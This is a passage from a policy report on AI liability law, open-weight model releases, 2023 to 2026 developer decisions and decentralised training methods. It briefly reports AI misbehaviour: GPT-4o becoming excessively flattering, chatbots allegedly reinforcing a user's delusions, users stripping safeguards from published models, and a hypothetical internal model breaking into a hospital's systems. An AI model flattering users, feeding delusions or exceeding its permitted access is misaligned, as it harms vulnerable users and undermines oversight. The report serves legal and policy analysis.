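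The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives the reply from the bill's supporters. It points out that the shutdown duty did not cover open-weight copies outside the developer's control, and that someone who fine-tuned a model for less than $10 million had no duties under the bill. It adds that developers already had to take reasonable care under ordinary tort law.

The reply answers the objection to the shutdown duty, at least for the final version of SB 1047, but only partly answers the objection to the duty of care. A company that hosts its model can block a dangerous user and correct a weakness the same day, while a company that has published its weights must rely on precautions it took before release. The same standard is therefore harder to meet for a dangerous open model, and the bill would probably have pushed developers of the most powerful models towards hosting. Whether that is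 unfair to open models or a reasonable response to a riskier form of release, it is the opposite of the decentralisation that liability is claimed to cause.

The bill would have affected few open models at first. When the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its rule on model weights in January 2025, it still knew of no open model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Small developers who feared the bill in 2024 were mostly worried about models they had not yet built, or about future open releases from companies they relied on, such as Meta.

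Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention open models. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi replied that the bill mostly required developers to have, disclose and follow a safety policy. Senator Wiener's office said the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Because the bill never took effect, nobody can observe whether it would have changed how developers released their models.

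### State laws on reporting and audits

The state laws that followed SB 1047 dropped most of its liability provisions and kept the duties to disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

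Whether these laws apply depends mainly on a developer's size and the kind of model it trains, so a large company can't avoid them by publishing its weights. A young company with a strong model may fall below New York's revenue threshold whether it publishes the weights or hosts the model itself.

The laws can still affect lawsuits indirectly, because a victim's lawyer could use a developer's published framework or an auditor's findings as evidence of what the company knew and what precautions it had promised. Liability also gives developers an incentive to test their models less, which mandatory disclosure counteracts. Ramakrishnan considers this incentive especially serious and concludes that the United States urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs.

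Other state laws deal with liability more directly. A California law prevents defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm it did. Another, SB 243, lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. A bill in Florida would let minors and their guardians claim up to $10,000 per violation from the operators of such services. Rules aimed at operators give companies a reason to publish model weights, because a company that only publishes a model does not operate a chatbot. But whoever runs the chatbot then becomes the operator, and cannot easily hide because customers need to be able to find it.

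Congress has done less. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers in federal court under product liability principles. Another Senate bill would require online platforms to use reasonable care in designing features that keep minors engaged, but the House passed its own child-safety bill, the KIDS Act, without that duty. In August 2026 Axios still described the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images, as the main AI law Congress had enacted.

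### How American courts would treat a released model

Without a federal liability law, most American victims depend on ordinary tort law. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains this law to developers and policymakers. Ramakrishnan's later article goes through the arguments that would arise if a victim sued over a published model.

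The parties would first dispute whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care. People whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owe one, and it can include guarding against criminals. Florida's highest court held in 2008 that a laboratory keeping anthrax had a duty to prevent someone from stealing it and using it to kill. But courts often refuse to extend the duty to ordinary sales. Car dealers, for example, need not check that their customers have driving licences. A general-purpose model resembles both cases in some ways, since most people use it for harmless work and a few could use it to kill. Ramakrishnan considers the view that developers should never be liable for misuse indefensible, but he leaves open how far the duty should extend.

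If the developer owed a duty of care, the jury would decide whether publishing the model was careless. The victim could point out that anyone with modest technical skill can remove a published model's safeguards, and that the developer can't correct faults it discovers later. The developer could point out that outside researchers can study the weights in ways that a programming interface doesn't allow, and that open models may weaken the market power of a few large companies. Unlike strict liability, negligence law lets a court consider these benefits, so a developer with good reasons for publishing could win.

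If a company hosts its model and an employee reviewing suspicious accounts misses an obvious warning, a victim could sue. Publishing the weights removes that claim, because there are no accounts to review, but a court can also look at the decision to publish. Judges in the file-sharing cases disagreed about whether to consider such earlier choices. Judge Wilson looked at what Grokster could do after releasing its software, while Judge Posner looked at how Aimster had chosen to design its service. If courts follow Posner's approach for AI, a developer will gain little by saying that it can no longer control its model.

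The victim would also have to prove causation, which is where publishing the weights helps the developer most. Ramakrishnan notes that judges often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This reasoning helps a victim who knows which model the attacker used but can't prove that more testing would have prevented the attack.

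Liability law is less helpful when nobody knows which model the attacker used. American courts have occasionally solved this kind of problem. Women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, often could not tell who had made the pills, so in 1980 California's highest court let them claim damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. But those manufacturers had all sold essentially the same drug, whereas AI models differ in what they can do and how well their developers have safeguarded them. A court would therefore find it harder to justify making every developer pay for a crime that involved only one model.

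Negligence law largely excludes some kinds of harm, however a developer releases its model. It usually requires care only against physical injury or property damage, with limited exceptions for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan thinks the victim might have no claim under existing negligence rules if an AI sales agent defrauded a customer or a chatbot had sexualised conversations with a child.

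Product liability could fill part of that gap, but how it applies to AI is unsettled. No state court has clearly decided whether software in general is a product or a service. In a social media case, a California court ruled that the platforms were not products but allowed the negligence claims to continue. A Missouri appeals court, however, treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product.

Even if AI models count as products, non-commercial releases would almost certainly remain outside product liability. A company that gives away a model to promote its other business may still be subject to it, as it probably would be under the EU directive. Courts could extend product liability to non-commercial releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that this might also make a hobbyist liable for downloading a defective model and putting it online in a small app, because product liability normally applies to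 everyone in the chain of distribution.

### The chatbot injury suits

The first large group of American lawsuits concerns hosted chatbots, so judges have not yet resolved most of these questions about published weights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought after a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that the company's chatbot was a product and allowed the case to proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases before trial. A trial judge's early ruling does not bind other courts.

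The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits followed on a single day that November. In December a bank sued on behalf of the estate of a woman whose son had killed her after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions about her. By August 2026, Axios had counted a dozen suits against the company. The allegations included wrongful death, mental distress and creating a "dangerous public nuisance".

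Stored conversations do not settle every question about causation in these cases. In the Raine case, OpenAI responded that the boy had a mental illness before he used ChatGPT, so the parties may agree on every message and still disagree about why he died. But they can tell from the logs which model was involved. If he had used a downloaded model and deleted the conversations, his parents might never have learned that it played a part.

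The suits give companies a reason to avoid running consumer chatbots, but not necessarily a reason to publish weights. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, which it could do because it ran the service. A company that had published the same model could not have withdrawn it from teenagers.

### How the triggers compare

How publishing a model's weights affects a developer's legal duties and liability depends on what triggers them, and several triggers can apply to the same company. For example, a large developer that gives away a model to sell cloud services may escape the rules for chatbot operators but still be liable as a commercial supplier and for negligence.

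| Trigger | Main examples | Effect of publishing weights on the developer | Direction in which it pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | EU rules on updates; California's companion-chatbot law; SB 1047's shutdown duty (vetoed) | Lowers exposure if the developer really gives up the power to operate or update the model | Towards publishing |
| Commercial supply | EU Product Liability Directive; American product liability | Lowers exposure only if the release is non-commercial | Towards non-commercial releases, with little effect on companies that profit from publishing |
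| Release | SB 1047's ban on releases with unreasonable risk (vetoed) | Raises exposure, because the developer can't correct or recall the model | Towards hosting, or withholding the model |
| Carelessness | American negligence law; the EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Raises exposure if publishing was unreasonably risky; lowers it if victims can't prove which model did the harm | Towards more care, and towards publishing only where harm is hard to trace |
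| Developer size | SB 53; RAISE Act; SB 315 | Little or none | Towards smaller developers, whether they host or publish |

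## Which developers published their model weights, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, Google and Character.AI have all been sued over their chatbots. OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some models but keep their best ones on their own servers, and Character.AI responded by restricting its service. If liability pushed AI companies to publish weights, these three should be among the most eager to do it. Meta, which published its leading models for years, began keeping them closed in April 2026.

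| Date | Release decisions | Legal events around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Meta gives approved researchers the first Llama model | None aimed at model developers |
| July 2023 | Meta publishes Llama 2 and allows commercial use | None aimed at model developers |
| September 2023 | Mistral publishes its first model | EU negotiators still debating the AI Act |
| February 2024 | Google publishes its first Gemma models | Senator Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
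| July 2024 | Meta publishes Llama 3.1, its largest model so far | SB 1047 pending; AI Act enters into force on 1 August |
| September 2024 | Meta publishes Llama 3.2 but withholds part of it from the EU | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 four days later |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 | First chatbot injury suit against Character.AI, filed in October 2024, under way |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss on the 5th | AI Act duties for general-purpose models apply from the 2nd; the Raine family sues OpenAI on the 26th |
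| April 2026 | Meta launches Muse Spark as a closed model | Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle five suits in January |
| October 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Spark Open but keeps the stronger Muse Wonder closed | AI Act enforcement had begun in August |

### Meta's change of course

Meta offered the first Llama model only to researchers, but someone leaked the weights within about a week. Meta's licence for Llama 2 let anyone use the model commercially, except that companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. Few companies other than Meta's largest rivals were that big, so the term makes sense as a way of competing with them and has no obvious connection with lawsuits.

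Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the company's policy of publishing model weights in an open letter in July 2024. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on another company's closed AI. He also wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away would not undercut its revenue. In the invented example of a developer choosing how to release its model, hosting earned four times as much as publishing. Meta had almost no hosting revenue to lose, so publishing was worthwhile even without a threat of liability.

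Meta then changed its position. Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025, and critics alleged that its training data contained the answers to benchmark tests. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta then spent $14.3 billion on 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose cofounder Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer, and offered new staff pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta did not publish the weights of the first model that resulted, Muse Spark. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised at the launch to include open models in the Muse family.

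Meta has kept that promise with its weaker models. In August 2026 it published Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse Spark. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, three days after the launch of Muse Wonder. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, which Meta had already replaced with version 1.3 in early September. According to Constantin's *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026), Wang said that Meta would generally keep its strongest models closed, for reasons of both safety and capabilities.

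There is some evidence that the safety concern is real. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes Meta's judgement that one model, which reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. But Meta also has more to lose by publishing than it did in 2024, because it now offers developers access to its models through a programming interface, a business Zuckerberg had said Meta was not in. Fear of lawsuits may be part of what Wang means by safety. If so, liability led Meta to keep more control over its models, contrary to the claim that liability pushes AI development toward decentralised forms.

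### OpenAI, Google and Mistral

With gpt-oss, OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time in more than five years. Competition most likely prompted the release. Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history over open source and needed a different strategy.

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss that summer, then delayed it in July for more safety tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, to see what a criminal could do with it. The company concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use. Two days after publishing it, OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 as a hosted model. Because OpenAI kept running ChatGPT, publishing gpt-oss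 did not reduce its exposure to lawsuits over that service.

GPT-4o is a more revealing case because plaintiffs blamed it for several of the injuries. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite protests from users attached to it, and did not publish the weights. In the invented example, a developer that could no longer host a model profitably did best by withholding it, unless the law exempted published weights. OpenAI's choice fits that prediction, though it had other reasons to retire an old model.

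Google also publishes models that complement its hosted ones. Gemma is a family of small models, first released for developers and researchers, that is based on the same research as Gemini, which Google runs itself. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn accused Google of defamation after a Gemma model invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, but developers could still use it in other ways, and copies they had downloaded kept working. This is the closest case in the record to a legal threat leaving a model available mainly in its less controllable form. But Google had published the weights long before the complaint, and the website access it removed was a demonstration, not a major product.

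Mistral, a company based in Paris, announced its first model in September 2023 by posting a magnet link, which lets a publisher offer a file without hosting it. Mistral put its name on the model and said that open models could offer an alternative to an AI oligopoly, a position that suited a newcomer with few customers. By February 2024 it was also selling a larger closed model. It has since published bigger models, including the trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) describes Large 4 as a challenge to Chinese dominance of open models. Mistral remains subject to European law when it publishes weights, and Özcan and colleagues note that it reportedly committed to the AI Act's voluntary code of practice.

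### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

The Chinese developers published their weights mainly to attract talent, cloud customers and foreign users. American liability is a weak explanation because these companies have few assets in the United States. Publishing also did not exempt them from Chinese law, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, according to Özcan and colleagues.

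Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* calls it the largest open-weight model anyone had released. Releases on this scale have made the Chinese government more cautious. According to a July 2026 Reuters report, Chinese authorities talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the controls as aimed at the leading models.

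The draft would cover exporting a Chinese model, but not foreigners' use of one through an app, a website or a programming interface. However, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says open-source releases would get simplified licences and technology already in the public domain would be outside the controls. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open releases abroad by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The draft gives Chinese developers a slight reason to host their models rather than publish the weights, the opposite of the slight incentive the American AI Diffusion Rule would have created.

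### How close open models are, and who downloads them

The claim holds only if strong models appear in decentralised form. Open-weight models meet this condition, although estimates of the gap between them and closed models vary widely.

One way to measure how far open models trail closed ones is to count the months until an open model matches a closed model's score on a test. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, was 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 Epoch AI combined many tests into one index and put the average lag at about three months. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 6 to 12 months, based on work from 2024 and 2025. Another measure is the difference in performance at a single moment, which Özcan and colleagues put at about 15%. That percentage can't be converted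 into months without knowing how fast scores are rising.

By 2026 an open model could lead in at least one area. Govrin reports that Kimi K3 ranked first on a leaderboard for coding websites' user interfaces, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It also beat two slightly older American models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on a set of coding and agent tests, at roughly 40% lower cost. The leaderboard covers a narrow skill, so this result does not show that the overall gap has closed. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so they understate the lead of any developer that has a stronger model it has not released.

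In the year to August 2025, Chinese companies' new models received about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face's site, and American companies' received just under 16%. Most of the rest went to models from independent developers, community groups and companies elsewhere. The figures come from weekly download counts that researchers at MIT and Hugging Face collected for 851,000 models.

These figures are a poor guide to how much people use each country's models. A company's servers may download the same file hundreds of times, while one download by a cloud provider may serve thousands of customers. Small models also attract many downloads because they run on cheap computers. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most popular text models in 2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

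Counts of modified versions avoid some of these problems, because someone has to adapt a model and upload the result. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen, 140,000 of Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's models, according to AI Frontiers. By both measures, China appeared to have become at least as important a source of open models as the United States. They are not evidence that American liability was the reason, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes the popularity of Chinese models largely to price.

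### Did releases follow the legal calendar?

Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature (February to August). This is only weak evidence that developers did not fear the bill enough to hold back open releases until it was vetoed. Meta trained the largest version with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under half the bill's threshold, so the bill would not have applied to it even if it had been law.

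The EU AI Act gave general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 two extra years to comply, until August 2027. OpenAI had planned to publish gpt-oss in July but delayed it until 5 August for safety tests, missing the cutoff by three days. A developer trying hard to minimise its legal duties would probably have published in July.

At first sight, Meta's October 2026 releases look more like a response to the AI Act. Constantin points out that the Act's exemption from documentation duties rewards developers for publishing a weaker model while keeping their best one closed, as Meta did. The licence is one reason to doubt that Meta did this for the exemption. The exemption requires a free and open-source licence, but Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model comes with "limited commercial terms".

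The other is the model's size. The exemption does not normally cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A common approximation is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them at a time, so it would reach the threshold at:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 42 billion) ≈ 40 trillion tokens

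Meta trained one of its Llama 4 models on about that much text, so Muse Spark Open could easily be over the limit. Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters and a standard open-source licence, is much more likely to qualify for the exemption. The exemption would save Meta from writing some documents, but writing them costs little compared with training the model.

The injury suits are the most direct test of the claim that liability pushes AI development toward decentralised forms, and they count against it. The Raine family sued OpenAI three weeks after it published gpt-oss, so their suit cannot have prompted that release. In the year after the suit, OpenAI kept ChatGPT hosted while a dozen suits accumulated. Character.AI also kept running its chatbots instead of publishing its models, and it barred teenagers from open-ended conversations.

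### Licences that leave out Europe

A developer can also publish weights but refuse to license them in places whose law it objects to. Meta did this in September 2024 with Llama 3.2. The licence for the multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, gave no rights to people living in the European Union or companies based there, though they could still use products that others had built with the models. Llama 4 came with a similar exclusion.

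Meta had told Axios that July that it would keep its multimodal models out of the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. Its main difficulty was reportedly data protection law, which limited its use of Europeans' posts and photographs for training. The Llama 3.2 licence supports this, because Meta licensed the text-only models in Europe and withheld only the ones that handle images. The AI Act makes no such distinction, so it does not explain why Meta treated them differently. European data protection law lets individuals claim compensation, so liability may have played a part, but regulators' fines were probably a greater concern for a company of Meta's size.

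Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models, including a video generator from December 2024, exclude the EU, the UK and South Korea. The UK had no equivalent of the AI Act or the EU's new Product Liability Directive, so neither law can explain the whole list. All three have strict data protection laws, which are a more likely explanation, though Tencent does not give a reason in the licences.

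A developer that gives its model away can exclude Europe without losing the paying customers a hosted service would lose. The exclusion is only a licence term, and someone in Lyon can download the file as easily as someone in Chicago. But it may help the developer argue in court that it never put the model on the European market. If a court accepted this, European victims would find it harder to sue the developer even though the model was circulating in their country. The developer would still escape less liability than the claim describes, because it remains identifiable and people elsewhere can sue it.

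Nebius, one of the companies that host Muse Spark Open, is Dutch, so Meta does not seem to have kept the model out of Europe entirely.

### Competition, revenue and fear of misuse

In August 2025, AI Frontiers described an unspoken agreement among American companies to publish the weights of models behind the frontier and keep frontier models closed. Any explanation of the companies' decisions has to account for both practices.

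Weakening competitors is a good explanation for the open half of Meta's approach. When a model's weights are public, many cloud companies can offer it, and competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Rivals selling a model of similar quality then have to charge less. Open weights can also attract developers. Wang expects even developers in China to adopt Muse Spark Open, according to Kitson, and people who build on Meta's model are less likely to build on Alibaba's.

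Developers keep their best models closed because they need to recover training costs. Publishing a leading model's weights would create price competition that hurts rivals but also destroys the developer's own income from the model. Companies also fear that publishing would help others copy their models through distillation. The Manhattan Institute gives this as one reason the leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models.

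That reluctance helps show whether companies withhold models to protect revenue or to prevent misuse. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold a model that is better at hacking than anything criminals can already download, but publishing a model that several open ones have overtaken would add little to what criminals can do. Companies that keep overtaken models closed are probably protecting their business, although the risk of lawsuits would also give them a reason not to publish a model they no longer sell.

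National policy mattered more as competition between the United States and China grew. Wang argues that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American. Governments can also be customers. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* identifies six national projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, that built models wholly or partly on Mistral's.

### The American debate in 2026

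In July 2026 Axios reported that US officials had considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia organised a letter defending open weights, which more than 230 companies and organisations had signed by the end of the month. Microsoft (2026) published the letter, which says that US leadership in AI will depend on a strong open ecosystem rather than on "one frontier AI model". Both companies have commercial reasons to agree, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents them out.

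According to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first but joined within days. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He supported mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Masnick argues that Anthropic's conditions would take away much of what makes open models useful. Open developers would find it harder to satisfy tests before release, since they can't correct a fault afterwards, but that difficulty comes from how they release the model.

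In August, the White House presented a voluntary testing framework that would ask American developers to submit closed models with leading hacking abilities for government tests before release. Open models from American companies would be exempt (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). A developer could therefore avoid the tests by publishing a model's weights, which would make the model harder to control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the companies most likely to face the tests, and none of them responded by publishing its best model. The exemption does not explain Muse Spark Open either, because officials might not have asked Meta to submit its models even if they were closed.

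By autumn the debate was about what a restriction could achieve. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights and argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The founder of Drupal proposes in *Responsibility follows control* that a government should block a release only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. A ban that merely sent users to another country's models would fail the second condition, so restricting American open models would be hard to justify while Chinese developers keep publishing comparable ones.

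The laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute suggests that, in return, they should have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, which it said lowered the cost of AI across industries (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

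### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Some companies may be moving the other way, towards keeping their strongest models to themselves. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. In September Zuckerberg had called it quite dangerous for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them. Constantin contrasts his remark with Meta's decision to close Muse Wonder, but customers can use a closed model like Muse Wonder, while only a company's own staff can use an internal one.

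Keeping a model internal is a response to risk, and perhaps to liability, but it does not decentralise AI development. One company owns the weights, holds them on its own servers and can switch the model off. The company avoids product liability and has no customers who could misuse the model, but negligence law still applies. If an internal model broke into a hospital's computers during a test, the developer could not blame a user, and any claim would concern its own use of the model rather than its supply of the model to someone else.

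The loss of accountability comes from secrecy. Outside researchers cannot test an internal model, and victims might not know it exists. A court could order the developer to hand over its logs, but only after someone had reason to sue. Disclosure rules can help, and California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

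### What victims face after publication

Publishing weights makes it harder to stop a harmful model and trace its use, but it does not hide the original developer. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it restored the earlier version within days. It could not have done that with gpt-oss, whose weights it had published. People were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

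Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release. Casper and colleagues say that modified open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, a stranger strips out the safeguards and uploads the result under a false name, and a small cloud provider runs that version for a customer who uses it to commit fraud. The victim can identify the developer, the website that distributed the altered copy and perhaps the cloud provider, but the stranger may be impossible to find. The developer will say it released a safe model, the website will say it only stored a file, and the provider will say it did not know what its customer was doing. With a hosted model, one company would have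 done nearly all of these jobs.

The developer's position is weaker if it could have taken a precaution that still works after the model is copied. One such precaution may be to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which this filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. One method needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found that its version of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. If the technique becomes reliable, a victim suing for negligence could ask why the developer had not used it before publishing the model, and the developer could not defend itself by saying it had lost control of the model.

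## Training models on scattered computers, 2023 to 2026

The open-weight models compared so far came from companies that trained them in large data centres, so a victim could at least name the developer. A model trained on computers with many independent owners might have no developer the victim could name. Several groups have trained models this way, mostly with methods that build on work Google DeepMind published in 2023.

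### Why training needs fast links

A model learns by processing a batch of text, working out how each of its weights should change to predict that text better, and making the changes. The list of suggested changes, one for each weight, is called the gradient. In a large training run, thousands of chips divide up each batch, and each chip calculates a gradient from its portion. The chips have to combine their gradients before starting the next batch, or their copies of the model will start to differ. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips do this several times a second, so developers normally put them in one place and connect them directly.

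Home internet connections are far too slow to exchange the gradients of a large model during training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek's V3, trained over connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange of gradients would take about eight days, and training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last roughly 5,000 years.

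### How DiLoCo works

The usual solution is to exchange updates less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method whose name is short for "distributed low-communication" training. A worker, in this method, is a group of chips in one place. Training goes like this:

1. Every worker receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each worker trains its copy for several hundred steps without contacting the others.
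3. It then works out how far each weight has moved since the round began.
4. The workers average these changes. If a weight started at 0.50 and four workers moved it to 0.58, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.50, the average change is +0.04.
5. A second calculation, the outer optimiser, applies the average change to the shared model. It also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that keeps moving in the same direction moves faster.
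6. Every worker receives the updated model and starts another round.

If θ is a weight at the start of a round and θ₁ to θₖ are its values on k workers at the end, then:

average change = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) ÷ k − θ

In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million weights and exchanged updates every 500 steps. DiLoCo scored 15.02 on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This was slightly better than the 15.30 from conventional training with the same data and computing power, and it took 500 times less communication. Conventional training with eight times as many updates scored 14.72 but took eight times as long. The largest model tested had only 400 million weights, so the results did not show that the method would work for models people would want to use.

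The saving is easy to calculate for a model with 10 billion weights. At 32 bits (4 bytes) per weight, one full set of changes takes up 40 gigabytes. Suppose a worker takes 38 minutes to compute 100 steps and sends its changes over a connection of 500 megabits a second:

| Method | Data sent per 100 steps | Time spent sending |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 4,000 GB | About 18 hours |
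| Exchange once every 100 steps | 40 GB | About 11 minutes |
| Exchange once every 100 steps, at 8 bits per weight | 10 GB | Under 3 minutes |

The last row uses the settings of INTELLECT-1, the first model of this size trained across several continents. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) says that the model's workers computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then took one to seven minutes to combine their changes.

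DiLoCo becomes less efficient as workers are added, because their copies of the model drift in different directions between exchanges. Epoch AI says going from one worker to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If the same pattern continued to 10,000 workers, the run would need six times as much computing power as a centralised one to reach the same quality.

### Compression and Decoupled DiLoCo

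Workers can also send less in each exchange. INTELLECT-1 rounded each change to 8 bits. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, compressed the changes much further while training a model of 72 billion weights. Their software divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. This cuts each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each worker records what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

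The computers that trained Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than in conventional training. In each round they computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds, over connections no faster than those in many offices.

A slow or broken worker can still hold up the others. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version designed to address this. As in the earlier Streaming DiLoCo, workers send and receive the model in pieces while they continue training. A central program, the synchroniser, combines each piece as soon as a minimum number of workers have sent it. Late workers miss that update and catch up afterwards. The synchroniser also gives more weight to workers that have processed more data, so a slow one has less influence on the result.

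*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used this method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States. The regions communicated at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can often provide. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the required connection speed from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. With frequent simulated breakdowns, it kept chips doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 27% for conventional training. Models trained in the two ways scored almost the same on tests, at 64.1% and 64.4%.

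### One company or many owners

The training in Google's experiment was distributed but not decentralised, because one company chose the data, ran the synchroniser and held the finished weights. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) gives Meta's Llama 3, trained on 16,000 H100 chips, as another example of a run controlled by one organisation.

Companies link data centres mainly because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run that draws 10 gigawatts from the spare capacity of 23 American gas power plants. A 4,800 km fibre-optic network would connect the sites for about $410 million, adding less than 1% to the cost of building them. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large site where they can get one, because it is simpler to run.

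Researchers told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Linking data centres helps these companies build bigger models, but it does not create new developers that would be harder to hold responsible.

### The main decentralised runs

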